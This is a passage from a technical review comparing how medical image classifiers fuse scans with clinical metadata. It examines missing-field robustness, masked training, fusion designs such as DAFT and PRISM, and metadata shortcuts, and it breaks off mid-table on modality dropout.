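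In "Skin Lesion Classification Using Ensembles of Multi-Resolution EfficientNets with Meta Data", Gessert et al. anticipated that a network could learn to treat missing metadata as a sign of the unknown class, so they hid each of the three fields (age, sex and body site) with a probability of 10% during training. This doesn't seem to have been enough. On the official test set, the AUC for the unknown class was 0.775 with images alone and 0.612 with metadata. Metadata raised balanced accuracy from 72.5% to 74.2% in cross-validation, which left out the unknown class, but on the official test set balanced accuracy was 63.6% without metadata and 63.4% with it.

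The precaution probably failed because most blank tables still came from the unknown class. Hiding each of the three fields independently, with a 10% chance, blanks the whole table in only one case in a thousand (0.1³), or about 25 times in each pass through the main training images. The unknown class supplied 353 blank tables. If the other records were otherwise complete, about 93% of blank tables belonged to the unknown class.

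Gessert and colleagues also froze the image network before adding the metadata, so its features can't have deteriorated. The damage probably arose in the layers that combine the two inputs.

### Removing the table from a trained model

The most thorough withholding experiment is in *Masked Privileged-Information Distillation for Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification Under Missing Clinical Metadata* (Barua, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It used the Brazilian collection with 21 clinical fields, split by patient into 1,608 photos for training, 347 for validation and 343 for testing, so that all photos of one patient stay in the same part. This matters because many patients have several photos. *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* (2025) also found identical photos filed under different lesion numbers for the same patient, which the collection's creators confirmed was a mistake.

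The 21 fields become 81 numbers. A blank categorical field is a row of zeros. Removing a numerical field, such as age, also leaves a zero, which is that field's average because the team standardised the numerical fields.

They first compared ways of combining the inputs, using a large convolutional network called ConvNeXt-Base and all the metadata in the collection.

| Inputs | Balanced accuracy |
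|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.628 |
| Photo only | 0.673 |
| Both, concatenation | 0.790 |
| Both, residual gated fusion | 0.821 |

Residual gated fusion turns the photo and the table into vectors of 512 numbers each, h_image and h_table, and computes

fused vector = h_image + g × h_table

A small network calculates the gate g from both inputs. The gate also has 512 numbers, each between 0 and 1, and it blocks the table at 0 and lets all of it through at 1. Nothing multiplies h_image, so Barua and colleagues argue that missing metadata may not help but can never suppress the image.

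Both fused models did far better than the metadata-only baseline, so they were using the photos. The team then took one trained gated model and removed fields at random from the test patients' tables. The model's balanced accuracy fell from 0.814 with all fields to 0.679 with half of them and 0.452 with none.

The same network trained only on photos had scored 0.673, so the model trained on photos and tables together was 22 percentage points worse at classifying photos alone. Its score of 0.452 with every table blank was still well above the chance level of 0.167 for six classes, and only the photos could have produced that difference. The model clearly uses the image but can't work properly without the metadata.

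### Why the gate did not protect the image

The gate never multiplies the image vector, but adding to that vector can still cancel it. If one entry of h_image is 2 and the table contributes −3, the later layers receive −1, which has the opposite sign.

A blank table can still affect the model's output. The layers that process it add constants and rescale their inputs, so they can turn its 81 zeros into 512 nonzero numbers. The gate could learn to block these numbers, but only if training included blank tables.

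Missing fields in this collection may have contributed to the errors. Some fields tend to be missing for benign lesions, so an entirely blank table might push the prediction towards a nevus or a keratosis whatever the photo shows. Barua and colleagues don't break down the errors by diagnosis, so this is only a possibility.

It's also unclear which part of the network caused the problem. The image branch may have learned too little, because much of the diagnosis could already be predicted from the table. Or it may have learned enough, but the later layers handled its output badly when the table was blank. Training a new final classifier on the frozen image features alone would help separate these explanations, but the experiment doesn't include this test. If that classifier reached about 0.67, the image branch had learned enough.

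Nor does it show whether the gate handles missing data any better than concatenation. The team compared the two designs only with complete metadata.

### Hiding fields during training

The remedy that worked was masked training, which hides some of the clinical fields from the model during training. For each photo, Barua and colleagues draw a random number r between 0 and 1, then keep each field with probability r. They hide a whole field at a time, because blanking only part of a one-hot code would create a pattern that no real record contains. They draw a new mask each time a photo is used.

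Drawing r afresh helps because, if all 21 fields start out filled in, every number of remaining fields from 0 to 21 is equally likely. One table in 22 is therefore completely blank, or about 73 in each pass through the training photos. Hiding each field with a fixed probability of 50% would produce a blank table only once in two million cases. Gessert and colleagues' weaker masking also rarely produced blank tables, even with just three fields.

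The team combined masked training with distillation, in which one model learns from another model's predictions. The teacher is the large gated model, which always receives the full table. The student has the same design with a smaller image network, ConvNeXt-Pico, and about a ninth as many parameters in total, so that it can run on cheap hardware. The student receives the same photo but an incomplete table, and training minimises

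loss = 0.5·(error on the true diagnosis) + 0.5·T²·KL(teacher, student)

KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they agree. Suppose the teacher receives the patient's age and a record of bleeding, and assigns a probability of 70% to one cancer and 25% to another. The student is trained to approximate those probabilities even when both fields are hidden. They give it more information to learn from than the correct diagnosis alone.

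The temperature T is set to 2 here. Dividing the scores by T before turning them into probabilities makes the less likely diagnoses count for more. With two diagnoses, a split of 98% to 2% becomes 88% to 12%. The factor T² compensates for the smaller gradients that result.

The team trained four versions of the student, five times each, to separate the effect of masking from the teacher's. The table shows balanced accuracy on the test photos.

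| Share of fields kept | Masked, with teacher | Masked, labels only | Complete tables, with teacher | Complete tables, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.706 | 0.675 | 0.435 | 0.487 |
| 20% | 0.730 | 0.688 | 0.571 | 0.565 |
| 40% | 0.743 | 0.695 | 0.675 | 0.640 |
| 60% | 0.763 | 0.709 | 0.743 | 0.695 |
| 80% | 0.775 | 0.720 | 0.775 | 0.746 |
| 100% | 0.784 | 0.733 | 0.801 | 0.771 |

When all metadata fields were removed, the student trained with a teacher fell from 0.801 to 0.435 without masking, but only from 0.784 to 0.706 with it. Students trained on labels alone show the same contrast, so masking accounts for the robustness. The teacher mainly raised accuracy, by an average of 4.7 points with masking and 1.8 without. For the student trained on complete tables, the teacher even seems to have worsened the result without metadata.

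When the table was complete, masked training lowered performance by 1.7 points with a teacher and 3.8 without. For the students with a teacher, it outperformed unmasked training only when more than about a fifth of the fields were missing. A clinic that fills in nearly every field might reasonably prefer the unmasked version if it can rely on those fields staying available.

Masked training seems to have restored the use of photos only to about the level of an image-only model. Without metadata, the masked student that learned from labels scored 0.675, close to the 0.673 of the larger network trained on photos alone. The other masked student's extra three points came from the teacher. Barua and colleagues didn't train the small network on photos alone, so the comparison is between networks of different sizes.

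Farazi and Bithi's fracture model, which was also trained with some tables hidden, provides similar evidence, since it still performed slightly better than an image-only model when its metadata was withheld.

Barua and colleagues also looked at which parts of the photos affected the predictions. In three examples, the masked student's attribution map stayed on the lesion as fields were withheld, while the unmasked student's shifted to hair or a surgeon's pen mark. This adds little to the accuracy figures, because there are so few examples and such maps are generally weak evidence.

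### How far the skin-lesion results can be trusted

The test set contains only eight photos of melanoma. Balanced accuracy gives the six diagnoses equal weight, so one melanoma photo accounts for 1/8 of 1/6 of the score, or 2.1 percentage points. The gated model's 3.1-point lead over concatenation is equivalent to one or two of these photos, and so is the drop in accuracy from masking. These smaller differences could easily change with other patients. The five training runs don't remove this uncertainty, because the reported results come from a single split of the patients.

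The drop is much too large to explain this way. Without metadata, the masked student scored 27.1 points higher than the unmasked one, but all eight melanoma photos together account for only 16.7 points.

A more serious limitation is that all the photos come from the same programme in Brazil. The test also removed fields at random, whereas real records tend to be missing whole blocks of questions. Masked training can in principle include such gaps, but 21 fields allow about two million combinations of missing fields, and the student model was trained on only a small share of them.

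### Other designs for incomplete tables

Barua and colleagues describe MetaBlock-SE, which Bouzon and colleagues published in 2025, as the only earlier work on this collection to address missing metadata directly. MetaBlock-SE writes the available fields as text and uses a language model to turn it into a vector, so missing fields don't have to be filled with a number. Barua and colleagues report that it reached a balanced accuracy of 70.2% and that Bouzon and colleagues tested it with up to 70% of the metadata missing. When more than 50% was missing, it did worse than models that used only the photos.

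Bouzon and colleagues trained a separate model for each rate of missing data, so unfamiliarity with blank fields can't explain the poor performance. Training with a sparse table seems to have interfered with learning from the photo.

In *GAMF-Net*, Zhuo, Yan and colleagues (2026) reran MetaBlock-SE with a patient-level split and a smaller image network. MetaBlock-SE scored 62.1%, compared with 61.5% for photos alone, so the metadata added almost nothing even when the only missing fields were those already blank in the collection.

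GAMF-Net itself offers a firmer guarantee than Barua and colleagues' gate. It sorts ten fields into three groups (age, history of cancer, and facts about the lesion) and gives the network a flag for every field. The image branch produces a score for each diagnosis, and each group adds a correction:

final score = image score + average correction from the groups that have data

If all three groups of clinical fields are blank, there is no correction, so the final score equals the image score. The image branch also has its own error signal, so it has to learn to classify from the image alone.

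However, this guarantee is untested on these data. Age and body region are always present in the Brazilian collection, so two of the three groups always have data. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove fields or groups systematically.

Their results do give some reassurance that the network wasn't relying heavily on blank fields as a shortcut. If the cancer history flags are missing for the same patients as sex is, they should be strong predictors of the diagnosis. But adding only the history group to the photo raised balanced accuracy from 61.5% to 63.0%, a gain smaller than the variation between test folds. Either the blanks in these fields are less predictive, or the network made little use of them.

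Atiq and Fattah (2025), in *Towards Explainable Skin Cancer Classification*, also switch off the metadata vector when there is no metadata table, and say this makes their model robust. Their evidence is a comparison with a model trained without metadata, which shows how much metadata helps but not how a model trained with metadata performs without it.

### Hospitals that never recorded a column

Data from the first wave of COVID-19 have more realistic gaps. Olar, Biricz and colleagues (2023), in *Automated prediction of COVID-19 severity upon admission by chest X-ray images*, used records from six Italian hospitals, some of which lacked entire columns. They used data from admission to predict whether a patient would need mechanical ventilation or die, with 1,103 patients for training and 486 for testing.

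They filled the gaps in four ways and trained several kinds of metadata-only model on each version. These are the cross-validation AUCs for two of them:

| Value used to fill a gap | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all patients | 0.834 | 0.838 |
| Average for the age group | 0.810 | 0.807 |
| Average for the hospital | 0.807 | 0.812 |
| Random draw from recorded values | 0.793 | 0.800 |

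The overall average did best, probably mainly because random draws add noise. It may also have helped models recognise hospitals. If a hospital never measured something, all its patients get the same average in that column, whereas randomly drawn values look like real ones. But this is probably a smaller effect, because logistic regression can't single out one value in the middle of a range, yet it lost about as much from random draws as the random forest, which can.

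The team had included the hospital as an input, so the models could identify it without such marks. Being at a particular hospital was among the influential variables in their analysis. This could reflect real differences between the patients, but it could also reflect how readily each hospital put patients on ventilators, a link that would not carry over to a seventh hospital.

The X-rays contributed little. In cross-validation, balanced accuracy was 0.596 for X-rays alone, 0.764 for X-rays and metadata, and 0.773 for the best metadata-only model. Olar and colleagues conclude that an X-ray at admission contains no information beyond the clinical data, partly because lung damage may not be visible yet. That is plausible, but the image-only model was weak, and a better one might have extracted additional information. The study shows how common missing columns are, but it reports no test on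 a hospital left out of training, so it does not measure how poorly a fused model performs when a new set of columns is missing.

### Moving to another camera and another mix of diseases

Few published studies test a fused classifier at a site where the mix of diseases or the recording of clinical fields differs from that in the training data. Shakir and colleagues' study is a partial exception. They trained a model on 11,259 images from two mainly dermoscopic collections (images taken through a magnifying skin scope) and tested it without adjustment on 1,376 of the Brazilian smartphone photos. The metadata were age, sex and body site. They replaced missing values with training averages and flagged them.

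Macro-F1 fell from 74.3% on the original collections to 54.9% on the smartphone photos. The mix of diseases had also changed. Nevi made up 70% of the training images but 18% of the smartphone photos, while basal cell carcinoma went from 5% to 61%. The odds of basal cell carcinoma against nevus were about 45 times higher at the new site. A model that had learned the old odds would need far stronger evidence from the photo than it should to diagnose basal cell carcinoma, although training gave extra weight to rare diagnoses, which would have reduced this effect.

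To see how much the disease mix mattered, the team repeatedly drew test sets with equal numbers of each diagnosis from both sources. The gap shrank from 19.4 to 14.8 points, so the difference in disease mix explains roughly a quarter of it. The rest could come from the cameras, the patients or the metadata.

They also trained versions without metadata.

| Version | Macro-F1, original collections | Macro-F1, smartphone photos |
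|---|---|---|
| Image and metadata | 74.3% | 54.9% |
| Same design without metadata | 68.4% | 51.6% |
| Simpler image-only design | 73.6% | 51.4% |

Metadata still improved scores at the new site by about three points. Compared with the better image-only version in each case, the gain was larger on the smartphone photos than on the original collections. This is the opposite of what a metadata shortcut would produce, and it makes sense for fields such as age and body site, whose links with skin cancer are largely biological. The evidence is tentative because the smartphone scores varied by two or three points between training runs. The team also retrained each version, so the comparison doesn't show how well the full model would work without its metadata.

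The study also does not test a change in how sites record the same facts. The team used only fields with compatible definitions and converted them to common codes before training. A hospital installing a finished product might not do this correctly. For example, staff at a new clinic might leave a tick box for bleeding empty when they haven't asked about it. The model would then receive "no bleeding" for these patients, with no flag to mark the entry as missing.

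Masking metadata during training prepares a model for missing fields but not for incorrect ones. Farazi and Bithi trained their model this way, and it still did worse with other patients' metadata than with none.

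## Comparisons of fusion designs

Masked training changes a model's input data but not its structure. Other researchers have changed the structure, usually because they think concatenation combines the scan and metadata too weakly. For shortcuts, the main question is whether the metadata can still affect the output independently of the scan. In plain concatenation they can, because the term w_M·m adds the same amount to the score regardless of the scan.

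### Scaling and shifting the image maps

One family of designs lets the metadata adjust the convolutional network's pattern maps. It changes each map F with two numbers:

F′ = α·F + β

The scale α multiplies every cell of the feature map, and the shift β is added to every cell. FiLM, a method developed for answering questions about pictures, computes α and β from the non-image input alone.

Pölsterl and colleagues proposed a version called DAFT (Dynamic Affine Feature Map Transform), in which α and β depend on both the scan and the metadata. DAFT first averages each map into a single number and joins these averages to the metadata. A small layer compresses the result to four numbers, which are then expanded into one α and one β for each map. The same age can therefore strengthen a map in one patient and weaken it in another, depending on the rest of the scan.

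DAFT's shift could let a network predict from the metadata alone. Suppose a feature map is zero everywhere because the scan doesn't contain the pattern it detects. Scaling by α leaves the map at zero, but the shift sets every cell to β, which depends on the metadata. Later layers can pass that value on to the output.

Dropping the shift would not fully prevent the network from using metadata as a shortcut. Suppose a map has the value 2 in every patient's scan, and the network learns a scaling factor α of 0.5 for 30-year-olds and 2 for 80-year-olds. The scaled maps then have values of 1 and 4, which differ only because of the patients' ages. Any design that multiplies image features by values derived from metadata has the same limitation, because multiplication guarantees only that image features of zero stay at zero.

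### What the DAFT experiments found

In 2021, Pölsterl and colleagues tested DAFT on brain MRI scans from a large Alzheimer's study, cropped to a cube around the left hippocampus. They used it to classify people as healthy, mildly impaired or demented and, in a separate task, to predict how soon patients with mild impairment would develop dementia.

The table had nine clinical variables: age, sex, education, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease, three protein levels in the spinal fluid and two measures from PET scans. It also had flags for missing values. The researchers divided the patients into five folds and tested on each in turn. These are the average concordance indices for time to dementia, with the standard deviation across folds:

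| Model | Concordance index |
|---|---|
| MRI alone | 0.599 ± 0.054 |
| Clinical variables alone | 0.719 ± 0.077 |
| Clinical variables and frozen image features | 0.693 ± 0.044 |
| Best of three concatenation networks | 0.729 ± 0.086 |
| DAFT | 0.748 ± 0.045 |

The table's large lead is medically plausible because the proteins measured in spinal fluid and by PET become abnormal before an MRI shows any change. A model that relied mostly on these proteins would be using good evidence. Concatenation added at most 0.01 to the table's score.

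DAFT's lead over the best concatenation network was 0.019, much smaller than the spread between folds, although Pölsterl and colleagues say it beat its competitors by a large margin. The comparison may be more precise than the spread suggests, because some folds are harder than others for every model, but they don't report the differences within each fold that would show this. On the validation data, two of the concatenation networks scored higher than DAFT (0.769 and 0.759, against 0.753).

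The diagnosis task gave a similar result. DAFT reached a balanced accuracy of 0.622, compared with 0.601 for FiLM and about 0.59 for the best concatenation network. DAFT's standard deviation across folds was 0.044, which is larger than its lead over either.

The researchers also trained versions of DAFT without the scale or without the shift:

| Version | Balanced accuracy, diagnosis | Concordance index, time to dementia |
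|---|---|---|
| Scale and shift | 0.622 | 0.748 |
| Scale only (β = 0) | 0.609 | 0.746 |
| Shift only (α = 1) | 0.581 | 0.743 |

For predicting dementia, the shift alone did almost as well as the full design, so scaling the image by the metadata added little. Scaling mattered more for diagnosis.

In the trained diagnosis models, replacing each patient's shift (β) with the training-set average hurt DAFT's performance more than doing the same to the scale (α). Adding random noise to β also did more harm than adding it to α. The trained model seems to have relied more on the shift, which can bypass the scan, even though a network trained without the shift learned to manage with scaling.

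This still doesn't show that DAFT was ignoring the MRI. Its β depends on the image averages as well as the table, so replacing β removes information from both. The paper doesn't report swapping patients' scans while keeping their tables, which would have tested this directly. DAFT scored 0.029 higher than the table alone, which suggests that it used the scan a little, but that difference is well within the spread between folds.

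DAFT showed less benefit in an independent test. *Predicting recovery following stroke* (White, Saranti and colleagues, 2023) used MRI scans and clinical data from 758 stroke survivors to predict who would have language problems months or years later. DAFT's balanced accuracy was 0.814, compared with 0.813 for logistic regression on three clinical fields, 0.805 for a 3D network given only the scans, and 0.800 for concatenation. Among patients with initially moderate or severe language problems, DAFT did worse than the regression (0.759 against 0.780).

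One of the three fields was the size of the damaged area, which software had measured from the MRI. The "metadata-only" model therefore already had some of the most useful information in the scan, so DAFT's similar performance is weak evidence of whether it used the image.

The best model in White and colleagues' study scored 0.854. Its input showed selected brain regions with the clinical fields drawn beside them as symbols, much like Singla and colleagues' grey bars. Without the symbols, the score was 0.811. The model scored only 0.823 without pretraining on everyday photographs, so part of its advantage over DAFT came from pretraining. Drawing the fields into the image doesn't force a network to use the brain regions either, because its filters can respond to the symbols alone.

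### Where to join the inputs, and how

A much larger comparison, *End-to-End Learning of Fused Image and Non-Image Features* (Holste, Partridge and colleagues, 2021), distinguishes the stage at which the inputs are combined from the operation that combines them. It used 17,046 breast images from MRI examinations of more than 5,000 women to predict which breasts had cancer or would be diagnosed with it within a year. Each image came with 18 metadata fields, and the test set had 4,909 images.

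| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Metadata only | 0.807 |
| Image only | 0.849 |
| Joining the two branches' probabilities | 0.888 |
| Joining image features to the raw metadata | 0.894 |
| Joining features from both branches, by concatenation | 0.898 |
| Joining features from both branches, by addition | 0.895 |
| Joining features from both branches, by multiplication | 0.893 |

Joining the features from both branches was significantly better than joining the probabilities (p = 0.003), perhaps because it lets the model learn that the same finding means different things in different patients. The other design choices made no clear difference. The best and worst fused models differed by only 0.01 in AUC, while using both inputs raised the AUC by at least 0.039 over using either alone.

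Metadata can reach the output directly in all of these designs. The fused models must also have used the scans, because they scored far above the metadata-only baseline. Holste and colleagues didn't measure how well the fused models would work without metadata, so their comparison can't show whether any design reduces dependence on it.

Holste and colleagues shuffled individual metadata fields. The most important was the reason for ordering the MRI. Shuffling it lowered the AUC by 21% in the metadata-only model and by 6% to 8% in the fused models. The scanner's software version was also among the most important fields, although shuffling it lowered the fused models' AUC by only about 1% or less. They acknowledge that its link with cancer would not carry over to other hospitals.

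Holste and colleagues may have accidentally turned the reason for the MRI into a shortcut that a model could learn without any medical knowledge. When doctors already knew that a breast had cancer, they often ordered the scan to "assess extent of disease", which would reveal the diagnosis. The researchers therefore replaced the reason in all cases of known cancer with one of the other three, chosen at random. But screening made up 65% of the test cases, while "diagnostic" and "other" made up about 11% each, so spreading the known cancers evenly among the three makes cancer much more common in the two small groups. The original reason also stayed on the record of a breast when the known cancer was in the other one.

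### Reducing the image to ten numbers

Liu and colleagues, who worry that image features will outweigh the clinical variables, extract the features with a frozen network and use discriminant analysis to reduce them to ten numbers. The method looks for a direction d in the space of image features that maximises

R(d) = (difference between the class averages along d)² / (variance within the classes along d)

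It then finds nine more directions, each at right angles to the earlier ones. A final classifier takes the ten resulting numbers and at most three clinical variables, such as age and sex. Because the metadata go straight into this classifier, it can still rely on them instead of the image, but they can't affect the frozen features.

On two tuberculosis datasets and two of skin photographs, adding the clinical variables to the ten numbers raised the AUC by 0.01 or 0.02. Adding them to all 512 features raised or lowered it by at most 0.01. The standard deviations across folds ranged from 0.01 to 0.08, so most of these differences could be noise.

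Liu and colleagues conclude that the full set of image features masked the signal from the clinical variables. It's also possible that age and sex are weak predictors of tuberculosis. A metadata-only baseline would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the study includes neither that baseline nor a test that withholds the image.

Discriminant analysis may even make the final classifier less likely to use the clinical variables. One of the tuberculosis collections has only 138 X-rays. With 512 features and about a hundred training images, the method can find a direction that separates the two training classes almost perfectly, even if that direction works less well on new patients. The classifier would then have little training error left to reduce with the clinical variables.

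### Letting the metadata weight the image: MetaBlock

MetaBlock, which Pacheco and colleagues developed for skin lesions, multiplies the image features by weights calculated from the metadata. These weights are meant to let clinical facts determine which visual features matter. MetaBlock then adds a second set of numbers, calculated from the metadata alone, to the result. Like the shift in DAFT, this addition means the metadata can affect the prediction independently of the image.

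Another weakness of this design is that poor weights can damage good image features. In *PRISM*, Bouzon, da Rocha and colleagues (2026) tested the design's successor, MetaBlock-SE, which reads the metadata as text. On MILK10k, a collection of 5,240 skin lesions from several countries, adding metadata lowered balanced accuracy from 0.45 to 0.53 on images alone, depending on the image network, to between 0.34 and 0.41, even though the researchers had withheld none of it.

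On the Brazilian smartphone photos, MetaBlock-SE again performed worse than the image-only models when most fields were "unknown". Bouzon and colleagues attribute this to the way it multiplies image features by weights computed from the metadata text. If the text is mostly "unknown", the weights are close to noise and distort the image features, which are the only useful input left.

### Starting from the image model's answer: PRISM

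Bouzon and colleagues' own design, PRISM, trains a network on images alone and treats its output as a starting probability. It then updates that probability with one metadata field at a time:

new P(diagnosis) = old P(diagnosis) × P(field value | diagnosis) / constant

The constant makes the probabilities of all the diagnoses add up to 1. For age, PRISM fits a normal distribution to the ages of the training patients with each diagnosis. For a field such as bleeding, it counts how often each answer occurs with each diagnosis. If a field is blank, PRISM multiplies each diagnosis's probability by 1, which leaves it unchanged.

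In one example, the image network gave a melanoma a 64% probability of being a nevus (a harmless mole) and a 24% probability of being melanoma. The patient was 82, an age at which nevi are much less common, and adding the patient's age raised the probability of melanoma to 46% and cut that of nevus to 8%. Adding three more metadata fields raised the probability of melanoma to 92%.

In PRISM, the metadata affect the output without passing through the image network. That network finishes training before PRISM uses any metadata, so the metadata can't have kept it from learning from the images. With an empty metadata table, PRISM gives exactly the image network's answer. By contrast, the gated model that Barua and colleagues tested performed far worse than an image-only model when they removed its metadata.

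The table compares balanced accuracy for one image network, DaViT-Tiny. Cross-attention is a more complex design in which each input determines how much weight the parts of the other receive.

| Collection | Image only | PRISM | Cross-attention | MetaBlock-SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian photos (2,298) | 0.677 | 0.772 | 0.733 | 0.694 |
| Extended Brazilian collection (16,318) | 0.678 | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.678 |
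| MILK10k | 0.530 | 0.546 | 0.506 | 0.410 |

PRISM did best on the original Brazilian photos, but most of its advantage disappeared in the larger collection, where more metadata fields were missing. There, its scores were statistically indistinguishable from those of cross-attention and MetaBlock-SE across the four image networks tested. PRISM is far simpler, though, adding fewer than 200 parameters to the image network, while cross-attention adds more than eight million.

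The gains on MILK10k may be less meaningful than they look. With another image network, EfficientNet-B0, PRISM raised balanced accuracy from 0.496 to 0.535, but it changed more predictions from right to wrong (10.8%) than from wrong to right (5.7%). Balanced accuracy rose mainly because accuracy on one rare class went from 0% to 44%. Averaged over 11 classes, that adds 4 percentage points, about the whole gain. The reported percentages suggest that this class had only nine lesions, so the improvement may have come from four of them.

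Bouzon and colleagues also tested how accuracy changes as metadata become available. They trained each model on the full metadata table, then revealed the fields one at a time, starting with those most often missing. PRISM was at least as accurate as the image-only model throughout. Cross-attention and MetaBlock-SE were less accurate than the image-only model when few fields were known.

This is partly due to how the other models encoded missing data. Age was never missing in training, so those models had not learned what its missing-value code meant. The researchers therefore repeated the test with age revealed first, and cross-attention still dropped sharply. They argue that unfamiliar codes can't explain the drop, but body region was never missing in training either, so its missing-value code was also unfamiliar. Barua and colleagues' results suggest that masked training would have reduced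 the problem considerably.

### The cost of treating fields as independent

PRISM multiplies the evidence from different fields as if they were independent among patients with the same diagnosis, but clinical fields often aren't. Suppose the image network gives melanoma a probability of 25% and a nevus 75%, which is odds of 1 to 3. A history of skin cancer triples the odds of melanoma, raising its probability to 50%. A second field records a history of any cancer, which by itself would also triple the odds. But a patient who has had skin cancer will answer yes to both questions, so the second answer adds no information. PRISM would triple the odds again and arrive at 75%.

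Bouzon and colleagues report a similar error. Their image network correctly identified a nevus, giving that diagnosis a probability of 66% and melanoma 17%. The patient had a history of skin cancer and of cancer generally. After both fields were added, the probability of melanoma was 46% and that of nevus was 22%, and PRISM's final answer was melanoma.

Evidence can also be counted twice when the metadata and the image carry the same information. If the network has already inferred the patient's age from the skin, multiplying by the evidence from age counts it again. A doctor might make the same mistake when adjusting the score of an image-only model. For this reason, the researchers left out the MILK10k fields that describe the lesion's appearance.

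Double counting makes the model overconfident. On the extended Brazilian collection, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.025 for DaViT-Tiny without metadata and between 0.052 and 0.066 for all four networks with metadata. Bouzon and colleagues correct this by dividing the scores by a temperature that rises with the number of known fields. This makes the probabilities less extreme but doesn't change which diagnosis ranks first, so it can't correct the misdiagnosed nevus.

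Modeling these dependencies doesn't necessarily improve performance. Bouzon and colleagues also tested a Bayesian network in which the probability of each field value depends on both the diagnosis and the image network's prediction. This Bayesian network has to estimate many more probabilities from the same patients. With DaViT-Tiny, it scored 0.730 on the original Brazilian photos, compared with PRISM's 0.772, and 0.661 on the extended collection, below the image-only model.

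Blank fields may also influence PRISM more than intended. PRISM skips them so that the model can't treat a missing answer as a sign of a benign lesion, but its published formula divides the number of lesions with a given answer by the number of all lesions with that diagnosis, apparently including those for which the field is blank. Suppose half the patients who answer a question say yes, whatever their diagnosis, but the field is blank for three-quarters of nevi and no melanomas. "Yes" and "no" then each get a value of 0.125 for nevi and 0.5 for melanoma, so either answer quadruples the odds of melanoma despite carrying no medical information. In the Brazilian collection, some fields are blank much more often for benign lesions, so the error could be large. Dividing by the number of lesions with a recorded answer would avoid it.

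### How the designs compare on a common benchmark

Most of these studies compare a new design with older ones that the same team ran. *VT-Bench* (Jia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested many designs on the same 11 prediction tasks, four of which involve medical diagnosis. The table shows AUCs for those four, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Best image-only model | Best metadata-only model | Concatenation | DAFT |
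|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (the Brazilian photos) | 0.805 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.886 |
| Breast cancer from mammograms | 0.794 | 0.809 | 0.758 | 0.675 |
| Heart attack from cardiac images | 0.649 | 0.778 | 0.745 | 0.738 |
| Pneumonia from chest X-rays | 0.616 | 0.629 | 0.581 | 0.628 |

Neither fused design beat the best metadata-only model on any of these tasks, and DAFT did better than concatenation only on pneumonia. Over all 11 tasks, concatenation ranked better on average (5.4) than DAFT (7.7), so the advantage that Pölsterl and colleagues reported for DAFT does not seem to be general. Element-wise multiplication was unstable. It worked tolerably for classification, but its typical error when predicting a patient's breathing rate was over 21 million breaths per minute.

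Most of the fused models were handicapped by their image branch, an ordinary ResNet-50. On the skin photos, ResNet-50 alone had an accuracy of 0.370 and a macro-F1 of 0.09, which is what a model gets by giving every lesion the same diagnosis. A vision transformer reached an accuracy of 0.578 on the same photos. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how typical versions of these designs perform than of what they could achieve with a better image branch.

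Jia and colleagues also measured reliance on the image, which most comparisons of fusion designs leave out. They replace a patient's image features with the average over the training set and record how much the error rises, D_image. They do the same for the metadata to get D_table, and calculate

image share = D_image / (|D_image| + |D_table|)

A negative share means that the model did better without the patient's own image.

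On the skin photos, the image share was 0.0% for concatenation, DAFT and two other designs. Removing the photo made essentially no difference to these models' accuracy. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because the photos contain useful information that another network could extract, and Barua and colleagues' fused models gained a lot from them. DAFT's more elaborate way of combining the inputs didn't prevent the problem.

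The likely cause is a metadata field, filled in after imaging, that records whether the lesion was biopsied. Jia and colleagues list 22 metadata fields for this collection, which matches the 21 clinical fields that Barua and colleagues used plus the biopsy field. Doctors decide on a biopsy after looking at the lesion, and in this collection they biopsied every cancer but not every benign lesion, so the field identifies every unbiopsied lesion as benign. This would also explain why metadata alone did so well here.

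The shares for other tasks are harder to interpret. For mammograms, the image share was 0.9% with concatenation and −57% with DAFT. Jia and colleagues checked the measure on three other tasks by replacing the average features with zeros, minimum values or medians. The sign of the share agreed with the original in only 63% of cases. For predicting the length of a hospital stay, the image share with concatenation was 40% using average features, 96% using zeros and 4% using minimum values. A single share is therefore weak evidence, although four designs with a share of zero on the same task are more convincing.

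A model that uses the image more can score lower on such a benchmark. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose image and text model, on the skin photos and their metadata. Its image share was 44%, but its accuracy was 0.709, compared with 0.748 for concatenation. The two models' ranking could easily reverse at a clinic that wanted a prediction before deciding on a biopsy, but the benchmark doesn't test this because it keeps the biopsy field in both training and testing.

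## Training methods that strengthen the image branch

Models still ignored the Brazilian skin photos when the inputs were joined differently, so several groups have changed how the model trains. Some hide the whole metadata table part of the time, and some compute a separate loss for each branch. Others train the image branch to match the table before it learns diagnoses, or discard the table after training.

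### Hiding the whole table

Masked training usually leaves some fields in place, but whole-input dropout hides everything from one source, so the model has to make some of its predictions from the scan alone. Gu, Saito and Ma (2025), in *Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout for Disease Detection*, applied it to chest CT scans. Their classifier combines a frozen image network and a frozen tabular network through a small trainable layer. They replace a hidden input with a placeholder vector, which training adjusts along with the other weights. Earlier versions of the method used zeros.

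Most versions choose at random which input to hide. Gu and colleagues instead make three predictions for every patient and add up the losses:

loss = −log p(scan, table) − λ·[log p(scan, E_table) + log p(E_scan, table)]

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the correct diagnosis, E_table and E_scan are the placeholders, and λ is 1.

Suppose p is 95% with both inputs, 90% with the table alone and 50% with the scan alone. The three terms are then 0.05, 0.11 and 0.69. In ordinary joint training, this patient would barely change the model, because the combined prediction is already nearly right. With the extra terms, the scan-only prediction accounts for about four-fifths of the loss.

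The team also added an earlier, contrastive stage, which trains the model to produce similar vectors for cases that belong together. It computes one vector from the scan, one from the table and one from both. For two vectors with dot product s, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−a·(t·s − b)))

where a is 1 if the two patients have the same diagnosis and −1 if they don't, and t and b set the scale and the threshold. Minimising it makes patients with the same diagnosis more alike, whichever input their vectors came from.

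Gu and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets. One has 1,837 scans of patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, and the other comes from a lung cancer screening trial with 12,498 participants. These are the AUCs:

| Task | Image-only baseline | Dropout model, scan alone | Best metadata-only baseline | Dropout model, both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot | 0.778 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.842 |
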